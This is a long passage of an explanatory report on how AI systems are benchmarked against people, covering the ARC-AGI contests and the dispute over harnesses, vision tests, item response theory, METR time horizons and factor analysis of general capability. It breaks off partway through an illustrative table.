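The December results also covered two contests that require entries to run offline on limited hardware and winners to publish their code. Four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles, and Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, up from the previous year's 24%. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that used an open Qwen model. On the contests' public leaderboards, it scored 87.2% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.6% on ARC-AGI-3. While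 playing the ARC-AGI-3 games, the system kept files of the rules it had confirmed and those it had ruled out, which it could reread later.

A model can do well on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and still do badly on the ARC-AGI-3 games. In ARC Prize's table, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 83.9% on the puzzles and 72.4% on the games, while an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1% and 5.8%. Some of that difference may come from the harness, which the table doesn't list.

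### The dispute over the harness

OpenAI's staff were puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, since the same model could finish commercial video games. They looked through its attempts and found two problems with the harness. After every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

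OpenAI then turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One retains the model's reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarizes a long conversation so that the model doesn't lose the beginning. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

OpenAI argues that it trains its models to build on their earlier thoughts, so a harness that deletes those thoughts tests them under conditions that don't occur in ordinary use. The settings also contain no hints about the games. The human testers, by comparison, were free to remember their plans from one move to the next.

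ARC Prize had argued the opposite when it launched the test. It wanted to measure how a model handles unfamiliar tasks without special tools, under the same conditions for every company. It worried mainly that a harness can contain a good deal of its designer's intelligence. With a harness from a team at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that gains from a specially built harness don't carry over to unfamiliar games.

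This worry is most convincing when people build a harness with the games in mind. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and use it to plan. They reran the games that went badly with a second model and kept the better score. ARC Prize doesn't count results on the public games. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

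OpenAI's two settings are much more general, so the objection to them is weaker. In March, ARC Prize intended to keep harnesses out of its official scores altogether, but its testing policy now allows both the standard harness and the Provider Adapter. The standard score is still informative because the standard harness lets a model write notes. The gap between Astra's two scores therefore suggests that the model was poor at writing down what it would need later. The system Frieder describes made a lot of progress using notes in ordinary files, although it had more tools than the standard harness provides.

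Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, criticizes the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% because the two models used different harnesses. The like-for-like scores are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. Constantin also notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". If Astra did little private reasoning at that setting, the adapter had little reasoning to preserve, and how it handled the rest of the history may have mattered more.

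The headline is still overstated. With both of OpenAI's settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games, which are easier, so Astra's 99.9% required a better model as well as a better harness. The adapter score better reflects what people can get from a company's system in practice. The standard score is better for comparing models under the same setup, though that setup may suit one company's training more than another's.

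### Ropes, patches and clocks

Vision tests have produced gaps between people and AI as wide as those on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) introduced ActiveVision, a benchmark of pictures that nobody can take in at a glance. One task is to follow a tangled rope from end to end and read off the labels along the way. Another is to count the fabric patches with the same outline as a template. People do these tasks by looking back and forth and keeping track of where they are.

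The test is meant to stop models from describing a picture in words once and then reasoning from the description. A program drew random shapes, positions and curves that are hard to put into words, and an image model turned the drawings into realistic photographs. The test has 17 kinds of task with five items each, or 85 in all. The best model, GPT-5.5, got nine right (10.6%), and Claude Fable 5 got three. Three people took the same test and scored between 94.1% and 97.6%, with an average of 96.1%.

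Three people are too few to establish how well the public would do. With only 85 items, sampling error alone means that GPT-5.5's true score could be anywhere from about 6% to 19%. The main finding still holds, because the gap between the people and the model is so large. GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks, but five items per task are too few to show that it can't do those tasks at all.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models lack active observation, which means returning to a picture to check a hypothesis. Models typically convert an image into a fixed set of tokens once, at the start, though in principle they can shift their attention among those tokens as they reason. The scores would also fit a simpler explanation, that the conversion loses fine detail which the models can't recover by going back to the tokens.

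Tools made a large difference here too. Coding agents that could write and run their own image-analysis programs scored between 24.7% and 50.6%. They were weakest at following paths, and they often failed to detect when their programs had gone wrong.

Reading an analog clock is a similar but smaller task, since the reader has to tell the two hands apart and judge their angles. On ClockBench, the best model scored about 50%, compared with 90% for people. Those scores are from early 2026 at the latest, and all the models in the ActiveVision study came out before GPT-6 Astra. Given how ARC-AGI-3 scores changed between March and September, we can't safely assume that either gap still holds for the best models at the end of the year.

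### Tasks chosen because models fail them

The main objection to these benchmarks is that their designers look for tasks that models fail, which guarantees a gap between people and models. ARC Prize does this openly. For ARC-AGI-2, it removed puzzles that search programs had solved in the 2020 contest and wrote new ones after studying what reasoning models did poorly on, such as applying several interacting rules at once. It then kept only the puzzles that people had solved.

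Choosing tasks that people solve and a model fails can create a gap in scores between people and a model that are equally capable overall. Suppose people and a model each solve 800 of 1,000 tasks, and their failures are unrelated. People will solve about 160 of the 200 tasks that the model fails. On a benchmark made up of those 160 tasks, people would score 100% and the model 0%. A second model that is no better than the first, but whose failures are unrelated to theirs, would score about 80%, which would look like an enormous advance.

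Real models' failures overlap much more than this. Nearly every model started close to zero on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, so the gaps were not just chance failures by one system. But as with Wu and colleagues' impossible requests, a low score doesn't show how common such failures are, and some of the later improvement may also come from how the tasks were selected. The problem is milder in ActiveVision because Zhang and colleagues drew a fixed number of items from each task generator, but they still designed the tasks around a weakness they suspected.

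Selecting tasks where models are weak matters less if the aim is only to find out whether any gap exists. ARC Prize says that artificial general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. One such task is enough to show that this hasn't happened, and the quickest way to find one is to look where models are weak. If skilled designers search hard and find none, that is better evidence that the gap has closed than a high score on a test that nobody designed to be difficult for AI.

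Defenders also argue that these tests direct research toward missing abilities. In a talk that AI Engineer (2025) summarizes, Greg Kamradt, who leads ARC Prize, recommended looking for problems that people can solve and AI can't, because these show researchers particular failures. There is some evidence that this works. OpenAI says ARC Prize's analysis of GPT-5.5's mistakes prompted the investigation that led to its two settings. Alexis Fox and colleagues won the first prize for papers in the 2026 contest with a method that gives a model a complete record of what it has seen and done and lets it search that record with code. Such a method could be useful for many long tasks besides games.

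Researchers can also raise a score without making AI better at other tasks. In 2026, a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. The previous year's winner scored 24% on the private puzzles. The new model is more than 2,000 times smaller than the one Frieder started from, and it probably can't do much apart from grid puzzles.

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas and not just applying known ones. Most people may not find invention easy, so the results from human testers will matter at least as much as the models' scores.

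## Comparing human and model difficulty question by question

People and a model can have the same average score on a test but fail different questions. If people miss the first three questions out of ten and a model misses the last three, both score 70%, but they get opposite results on six questions. Researchers compare people and models one question at a time to find such differences.

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) compared people and AI agents on 500 questions about collections of documents. Their overall accuracy was similar, but they often failed different questions. The paper measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that chance alone would produce and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. If people and an agent each got 80% of the questions right and their failures were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong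 on 4%, so their results would match 68% of the time and kappa would be 0. The actual values were between 0.06 and 0.24. At 80% accuracy, even a kappa of 0.24 would mean that the results match only 76% of the time. People missed 86 questions, and at least 70% of the models answered 24 of those correctly.

In other studies, researchers rank the questions by difficulty for people and again for models, then compute how similar the two rankings are. The usual measure, Spearman's rank correlation (ρ, or rho), is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If the strong form of Moravec's paradox were true, and tasks got easier for machines as they got harder for people, the correlation would be negative. The correlations measured on exams, word puzzles and reasoning questions have been positive, from about 0.1 to 0.7.

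### Item response theory

A failure rate depends on who took the test. If half of a group of models fail an item, the item may be hard or the models may be weak. Item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, separates the two with a formula:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* (theta) is the ability of the person or model, and *b* is the difficulty of the item. The discrimination, *a*, is how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the item's difficulty. When *θ* equals *b*, the chance is 50%. If *a* = 0, everyone has the same chance of success, so the item doesn't measure ability.

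Suppose a model has *θ* = 1 and an item has *a* = 1. If we estimate the item's difficulty from people's answers and get *b* = −2, the formula predicts that the model will succeed 1/(1 + exp(−3)) = 95% of the time. But if the item's difficulty for models is *b* = 2, the model will actually succeed only 1/(1 + exp(1)) = 27% of the time.

Researchers estimate these numbers from a grid of right and wrong answers by finding the values that make the grid most probable. Only the difference *θ* − *b* affects the result, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would change nothing. Difficulties estimated separately for people and models therefore have no common zero, and the example above assumes someone has already lined up the two scales. A rank correlation avoids the problem because it uses only the order of the items.

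### People and programs on the same grid puzzles

The largest set of human answers to the ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles comes from LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*. They recruited 1,729 people online and gave most of them five random puzzles each, with three attempts per puzzle. Average accuracy was 76.2% on the 400 training puzzles and 64.2% on the 400 harder evaluation puzzles. About a quarter of the participants in the evaluation group dropped out early, so the true average for that set could be anywhere from 55.9% to 68.9%, depending on how they would have done on their remaining puzzles.

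LeGris and colleagues then compared people with a system that had GPT-4o write thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle. On the evaluation set, only people solved 225 puzzles, only the system solved two, and neither solved seven. These counts overstate the gap between the average person and the system, because a puzzle counted as solved by people if any one of about ten solved it within two attempts. The average person solved 60.2% of the puzzles in two attempts, and the system solved 42.0%.

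People and the AI systems also made different kinds of errors. About 9% of people's errors on the evaluation set were copies of a grid already shown in the puzzle, compared with 3.5% for the GPT-4o system and 1.6% for a simpler system built on Claude 3.5. People also gained more from a second attempt, which raised their accuracy from 47.8% to 60.2%, while the GPT-4o system's rose from 38.5% to 42.0%.

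With only about ten people per puzzle, the difficulty of any one puzzle is very uncertain. If seven out of ten people solve it, the true success rate could be from about 40% to 89%. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that more than a third of the variation between evaluation puzzles is sampling noise. If so, even a perfect measure of human difficulty would correlate with these results at only about 0.8, and a correlation of 0.5 in such data would understate the true relation.

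The best models now score above 96% on these puzzles, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), so they make too few errors to rank the puzzles by difficulty for models.

### Errors on easy questions

A model can fail more often as questions get harder and still fail too many easy ones. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) looked for a level of difficulty below which people could safely rely on a model. They tested 32 models dating from 2020 to 2023 in OpenAI's GPT series, Meta's LLaMA series and the open BLOOM project. The tasks were additions, anagrams, geography questions, science questions and edits to short texts, each with 15 wordings of the instructions.

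Most kinds of task had their own measure of difficulty, such as the number of carries in an addition or the number of letters in an anagram. The researchers used a survey to convert these measures to a common scale, the percentage of people expected to fail.

Errors became more common as difficulty rose in almost every combination of task and model family, but they occurred at nearly every level of difficulty. The one exception was GPT-4 on easy science questions, where it was almost perfect. No LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest questions right, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly on medium and hard questions.

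Some people are expected to fail even the "easy" questions on this scale. Unscrambling the letters "efe", for example, has an expected failure rate of 18%. The scale also measures people's expectations of failure rather than their actual results. Expectations may matter more for deciding when to trust a model, though, because people choose what to delegate before they see the answer.

### Exams that students have taken

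Exams provide much better data on human difficulty. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used four sets of exam questions whose difficulty had been measured in trials with real students. More than 300 medical students had answered each of the medical questions. The researchers treated 21 models as a class of students and estimated each question's difficulty for models, using the version of the formula in which *a* is the same for every question.

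| December 2025 | Questions | Correlation between model and student difficulty | All questions: at least 90% of models right | Hardest third for students: at least 90% of models right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 667 | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| SAT math | 1,385 | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% |

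On the medical exam, the models did almost as well on questions students found hard as on those students found easy. On SAT math, they did clearly worse on the questions students found hard, although about a third of the hardest questions were still easy for nearly every model.

The mismatch was almost entirely in the models' favor. Among the questions that students found easiest, the share that most models failed was between 0% and 1.3%. The jagged frontier also includes tasks that are easy for people and hard for models, but these exams contain few of them. That may be because exam questions are self-contained text with a known answer, much like what models are trained on.

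The low correlations are partly a ceiling effect. If all 21 models get two questions right, the data can't show which is harder for them. GPT-5 got 92% of the SAT math questions right and Llama 2 7B got 23%, so the correlations describe the mistakes of older and smaller models more than those of the best ones. Contamination could also lower the correlations, since hard questions can become easy for a model that has already seen them in training.

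### Asking models what students find hard

Li, Chen and colleagues also gave each model the questions with their correct answers and asked it to estimate how hard students would find them. Averaged over models and exams, these estimates had a correlation of 0.28 with the actual difficulty for students, about the same as the correlation for difficulty estimated from the models' own errors. GPT-4.1's estimates had the highest correlation, at 0.44. GPT-5 answered the most questions correctly (95%), but its estimates had a correlation of only 0.34.

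The more advanced models usually underestimated how hard students found the questions. Seeing the correct answer may have contributed, since a problem often looks simpler once its solution is known. Telling a model to act as a weak student made little difference, typically changing its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Averaging a model's predictions over several such roles did help, raising GPT-5's correlation to 0.47. The researchers attribute this gain to averaging out noise rather than to successful imitation of students.

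The models' difficulty estimates were also a poor guide to their own mistakes. When a question that a model got wrong was compared with one it got right, the model had rated the missed question as harder only 56% of the time on average, while guessing would give 50%. For GPT-5 the figure was 67%. The models had been asked to estimate difficulty for students rather than for themselves, which weakens this as evidence of poor self-knowledge.

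### Closer matches in reasoning and word puzzles

Reasoning questions have produced a higher correlation. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), people and models answered 160 items by choosing the most likely explanation for a set of facts. People's accuracy and the models' accuracy correlated at 0.67 after adjusting for question length. People got 82.5% right on the items that DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly and 47.8% right on those it got wrong.

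The paper argues that models that had memorized the items would have answered nearly all of them correctly, so errors shared with people suggest reasoning. This counts against complete memorization, but flawed items could also explain the shared errors. On the items that at least 75% of the models failed, people were right 48.7% of the time, about what guessing would give. Some of those items may be ambiguous or have a disputable answer, so people and models could both fail them even if they reasoned differently.

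A strong model can solve many of the questions that people get wrong, even when weaker models tend to struggle with the same questions as people. *The Shared Word* (2026) grouped Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human answers were correct. Aya Expanse 32B, an open model, solved 46.8% of the puzzles that all three people got right and 17.8% of those that all three missed. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three missed. The researchers looked through these puzzles and could not find a single cause.

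For spelling puzzles, *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports correlations with human difficulty of 0.28 to 0.42 for seven models. The models agreed with one another somewhat more, at 0.46 on average, but that was measured on whole puzzles, while agreement with people was measured on single words, where results are noisier. Comparing whole tasks gives few data points. *HUME* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between people's and language models' scores over only 19 combinations of task and language, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

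### Human completion time as a measure of difficulty

Failure rates work badly for long projects, since few people can spend a day on each item and most of those who can are experts. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, uses the time a task takes instead. For Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, skilled professionals worked on tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity while METR timed them. The 170 tasks ranged from picking out a certain type of file, which takes three seconds, to projects of many hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Each AI agent then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted this curve:

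P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*)))

This is the item response formula with the logarithm of the human time, *t*, in place of difficulty. The agent's ability is log *h*, where *h* is its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. The slope, *β*, measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR found an average slope of about 0.6 when it measured time in doublings. At that slope, an agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed on 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

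Over the whole set, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rates. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimated difficulty purely from which models succeeded on which tasks. On METR's tasks, human time accounted for 81% of the variation in these estimates. Both results use METR's data, so the second does not independently confirm the first, but it does show that the two ways of measuring difficulty agree.

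This close fit depends on a wide range of task lengths, from about one second to 30 hours. Over narrower ranges, time can be a poor guide to difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 METR tasks and 26 models with a flexible curve, and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Exam questions all take minutes at most, which is one reason their correlations look so weak compared with METR's.

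### Tasks of the same length

Two tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon is mostly an average over tasks the model can do and tasks it can't, and you can't tell which kind a task is from how long it takes people.

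The same fact complicates a popular interpretation of the curve, that an agent has some chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of work. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that we can't tell from the curve whether failures come from such mistakes or from differences between tasks. Suppose an agent never fails on half of its tasks, and on the rest its chance of success halves with every ten minutes of task length. It will succeed on 75% of ten-minute tasks and 62.5% of twenty-minute tasks. Its success rate falls by a quarter over the first ten minutes and by only a sixth over the next ten, so the agent seems to become more reliable as it works. This happens only because the tasks it never fails make up a larger share of its successes at longer lengths. Running the same task repeatedly can separate the two explanations.

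Human times are also uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid measured time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Even good measurements depend on who does the task. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting for errors in the times might shorten the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

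Contamination seems to be a smaller problem. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and removing them left most models' horizons much the same. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, which METR attributes to high and apparently legitimate scores on a few public research tasks.

The most serious problem with using these data for current models is that the task set has too few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the original set were between one and four hours long, the range that the best models passed through in 2025. By early 2026, the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. METR now warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable, and the last model it added was an early version of Claude Mythos in May 2026. These data therefore can't show how closely a task's difficulty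 for the best models of late 2026 follows the time humans need to do it.

### Differences between kinds of work

How long a task takes people predicts a model's success less well outside software. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers judged the output of 41 language models on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based job task. When tasks were ten times as long, the success rate fell only from 60% to about 53%. With METR's average slope, it would have fallen to 17%. In about half of the job families, length had no detectable effect.

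Some of this difference may come from how task times and success were measured. The workers reported the task times themselves, and random errors in those reports flatten any measured slope. They also judged whether a manager would accept the result, whereas METR's tasks have automatic checks, and one bug can make a solution fail. Longer tasks may also not be harder for a model. A long report can consist of many similar paragraphs, while a long programming task often has steps that depend on earlier ones.

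In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR found similar differences between benchmarks. In competitive programming, the time a problem took people was closely related to models' success. For questions about videos, the length of the video made little difference, probably because a question about an hour of film may depend on only a few moments. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the time people needed predicted the results of weaker models but not of the strongest, which did almost as well on questions that took people a long time as on quick ones.

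Even where the time a task takes people predicts AI success within each kind of work, it can be a very poor guide across different kinds. In 2025, METR estimated that AI agents' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen than for software and reasoning tasks. By that estimate, a two-minute task with a mouse was about as hard for an agent as a programming task of one to three hours.

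AI agents were still uneven at computer use in June 2026, when *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) sorted tasks by how long a skilled person would need. Tasks that were harder for people by this measure were also more often hard for agents, but agents still had difficulty with 44.4% of the easy tasks, compared with 57.4% of the medium ones and 76.3% of the hard ones. Many of the easy tasks that were hard for agents required close timing between seeing and acting, or checking a result in more than one form, such as text and images. People do both with little effort, so the time they need doesn't reflect how hard these tasks are for agents.

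## Whether one general ability explains scores across models

The questions that are hard for models often differ from those that are hard for people, but models rank in much the same order from one benchmark to the next. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. If a single ability produced all these scores, one number would describe a model fairly well and its uneven performance would matter little. Researchers have investigated this possibility with factor analysis, a method that psychologists developed to study human intelligence.

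### From a table of scores to a general factor

The analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. Researchers put the columns on a common scale, by subtracting each column's average and dividing by its standard deviation, and compute the correlation between every two columns. They then look for the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, or larger weights would always win.) This sum is the first principal component, and its share of the variance is its own variance divided by the total for all the columns. If *k* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the share is

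(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*

Ten unrelated tests give a share of 10%, and ten tests that correlate at 0.7 give 73%. Factor analysis in the strict sense excludes variation specific to each test, including chance errors, so it usually gives a lower share. When all the weights are positive, the result is a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation across the tests.

In 1904, Charles Spearman described this pattern in people. People's scores on different cognitive tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and the general factor, *g*, accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation. Psychologists still disagree about what *g* is. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes psychometric *g*, a statistical regularity, from psychological *g*, a single mental capacity that would explain it.

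Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that scores on different tests can correlate even if there is no general ability. Suppose people have only 1,000 unrelated skills, and each test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests will then share about 250 of their 500 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5, which is roughly the human figure.

### Results for language models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analyzed scores from GPT-3 and its contemporaries and found three factors, interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modeling (predicting the next token). The statistical fit was poor because the study had barely more models than tasks. Models with extra training in following instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor but lower on language modeling, so a change that improves one ability may harm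 another.

With a much larger sample, Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found one strong general factor. They had expected four narrower abilities beneath it, as in theories of human intelligence, but found only one, which combined reading with specialized knowledge. The published figure for the general factor's share is 65.6%, though later papers sometimes quote 85%, from an earlier version of the work. The 12 tests were all in text and most came from one collection of exams, which probably raised the correlations. Even so, the average correlation of 0.73 was higher than the 0.55 to 0.60 typical of the verbal parts of a human intelligence test.

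Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used the same kind of regularity for forecasting. An ordinary scaling law describes how performance improves with computing power within one family of models that a developer trained in the same way. Ruan and colleagues instead computed a few capability scores, *S*, from the benchmark results of many families and related them to training compute, *C*:

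*S* ≈ *θ* log *C* + *ν*

The constants *θ* and *ν* differ between families because some developers get more ability from the same amount of computing. Within each family, the line fitted the first capability score closely (*R*² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit). The researchers then predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent using only data from models weaker than GPT-3.5. A general factor can therefore be useful for prediction even if nobody knows what it consists of.

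Later studies also found a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) treats this as a defect in the tests, because it suggests that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by the general factor |
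| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% by the first component, 97% by the first three |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by the first component |

These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different methods and some used very few tests. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, analyzed a more varied set of benchmarks, all from 2023 or later, and found that the first component explained only about half of the variance.

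### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Few models take the same tests, since old benchmarks become too easy and developers stop reporting them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this with a formula that puts models and benchmarks on one scale:

score = 1/(1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

This is the item response formula with a whole benchmark in place of a single question. *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the slope. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.

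Scores from models that took two benchmarks make it possible to compare models that took only one of them. Suppose *α* is 1 for both an old test and a new one, and a model scores 73% on the old test and 27% on the new. Its capability is then one unit above the old test's difficulty and one unit below the new test's, so the new test is two units harder. If a second model takes only the new test and scores 50%, its capability equals that test's difficulty, and the formula predicts that it would score 88% on the old test.

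The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this method to 41 benchmarks. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* averages nine tests using weights the company chose. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores are meaningful only relative to one another. Epoch intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that, as with IQ, this equal spacing comes from the assumptions of the statistical model.

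Ho and colleagues say they chose a single number for simplicity, and acknowledge that it can't fully describe what a model can do. Their formula still works quite well. It accounted for 81% of the variation in scores, on average, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

### Models that specialize

The errors in these predictions show some specialization. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Burnham also found a weak second component in Epoch's data. Models that score high on it are relatively strong at working as agents and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest-scoring models were all from Anthropic.

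The pattern continued in 2026, though it may be fading. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that recent Claude models still did better at software than their general scores would predict. In mathematics, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored within one point of their general scores, while earlier models had fallen further behind.

Models from different developers can also have different relative strengths on similar tasks. Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, counted the distinct, coherent ideas models produced in answer to general and scientific questions. The two counts correlated at 0.76, so each leaves about 42% of the variation in the other unexplained. Anthropic's models did relatively better on the scientific questions and OpenAI's on the general ones.

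Two numbers per model may be enough to summarize its benchmark scores for many purposes. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, covering 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two factors explained over 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks they shared. Predictions of hidden scores using two factors had a median error of 4.6 percentage points.

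Analyses of individual questions find more structure. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used answers from more than 4,000 models and settled on a general factor plus a separate factor for each of six benchmarks. They also found that as models grew, performance could improve on one benchmark while declining on another. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) extracted three factors from 858 questions: quantitative reasoning, everyday procedures and resistance to common misconceptions. Each was most prominent in questions from a different benchmark, so the factors may partly reflect how each benchmark's authors wrote their questions. In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026), most academic subjects closely followed a common trait, while mathematics and physics departed from it most clearly.

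The number of factors depends heavily on the analysis. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, first found a dominant factor that made up 72% of the variation the factors explained together. A revised analysis, which separated a model's size from its abilities and rescaled the scores to stretch differences near 0% and 100%, split it into factors of 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns attributes the change to separating size from abilities, but rescaling seems to explain most of it, because a version that rescaled the scores and ignored size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%).

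Krakauer's evidence for specialization has a similar weakness. After removing the first component from scores on five tests, Krakauer found that most pairs of tests correlated negatively, with an average of −0.24. But the component weighted the five tests almost equally, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, and the average correlation has to be near −1/4 whether or not models specialize. Contest mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated positively (0.59), as did grade-school arithmetic and coding (0.53). These correlations are more interesting, but they come from only 19 models.

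### Size, compute and release date

Scores on unrelated benchmarks can correlate because newer models are generally better. A model from 2025 was trained with more computing power, more data and better methods than one from 2019, and it will beat the older model on almost any test. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren of all ages because both increase with age. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks tend to correlate more strongly when they cover models with a wide range of release dates.

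Researchers can remove part of this effect by subtracting the score they would expect from a model's release date or size. When Krakauer removed a straight-line trend over time, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Kearns found that controlling for the number of weights lowered the average correlation among 19 tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Hardy and colleagues linked about 40% of the variation in scores to size. These adjustments leave a sizable general factor, though they can't remove the effects of better data or a more skilled developer. Many open models are also lightly modified copies of one another, so a sample of thousands of models contains far fewer independent cases.

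Krakauer also reports that the general factor's share on four tests fell to 64% when reasoning models arrived in late 2024. But only four models from that period had complete scores, far too few to establish a trend.

What remains could have two causes, which Burnham calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so a developer who improves that ability raises scores on all of them. In the contingent case, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each separately. Both would produce a strong general factor. Burnham takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent case, because Anthropic's focus on coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better test would use an unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for and check whether scores on it still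 followed the general factor. Such a benchmark is hard to find because outsiders rarely know what a model's training included.

### Failures that every model shares

Factor analysis explains differences between models, so it can't detect a weakness that all of them share, as these invented scores show.

| | Law exam | Coding | Mathematics | Counting the fingers in a drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
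| Model A | 30 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Model B | 45 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
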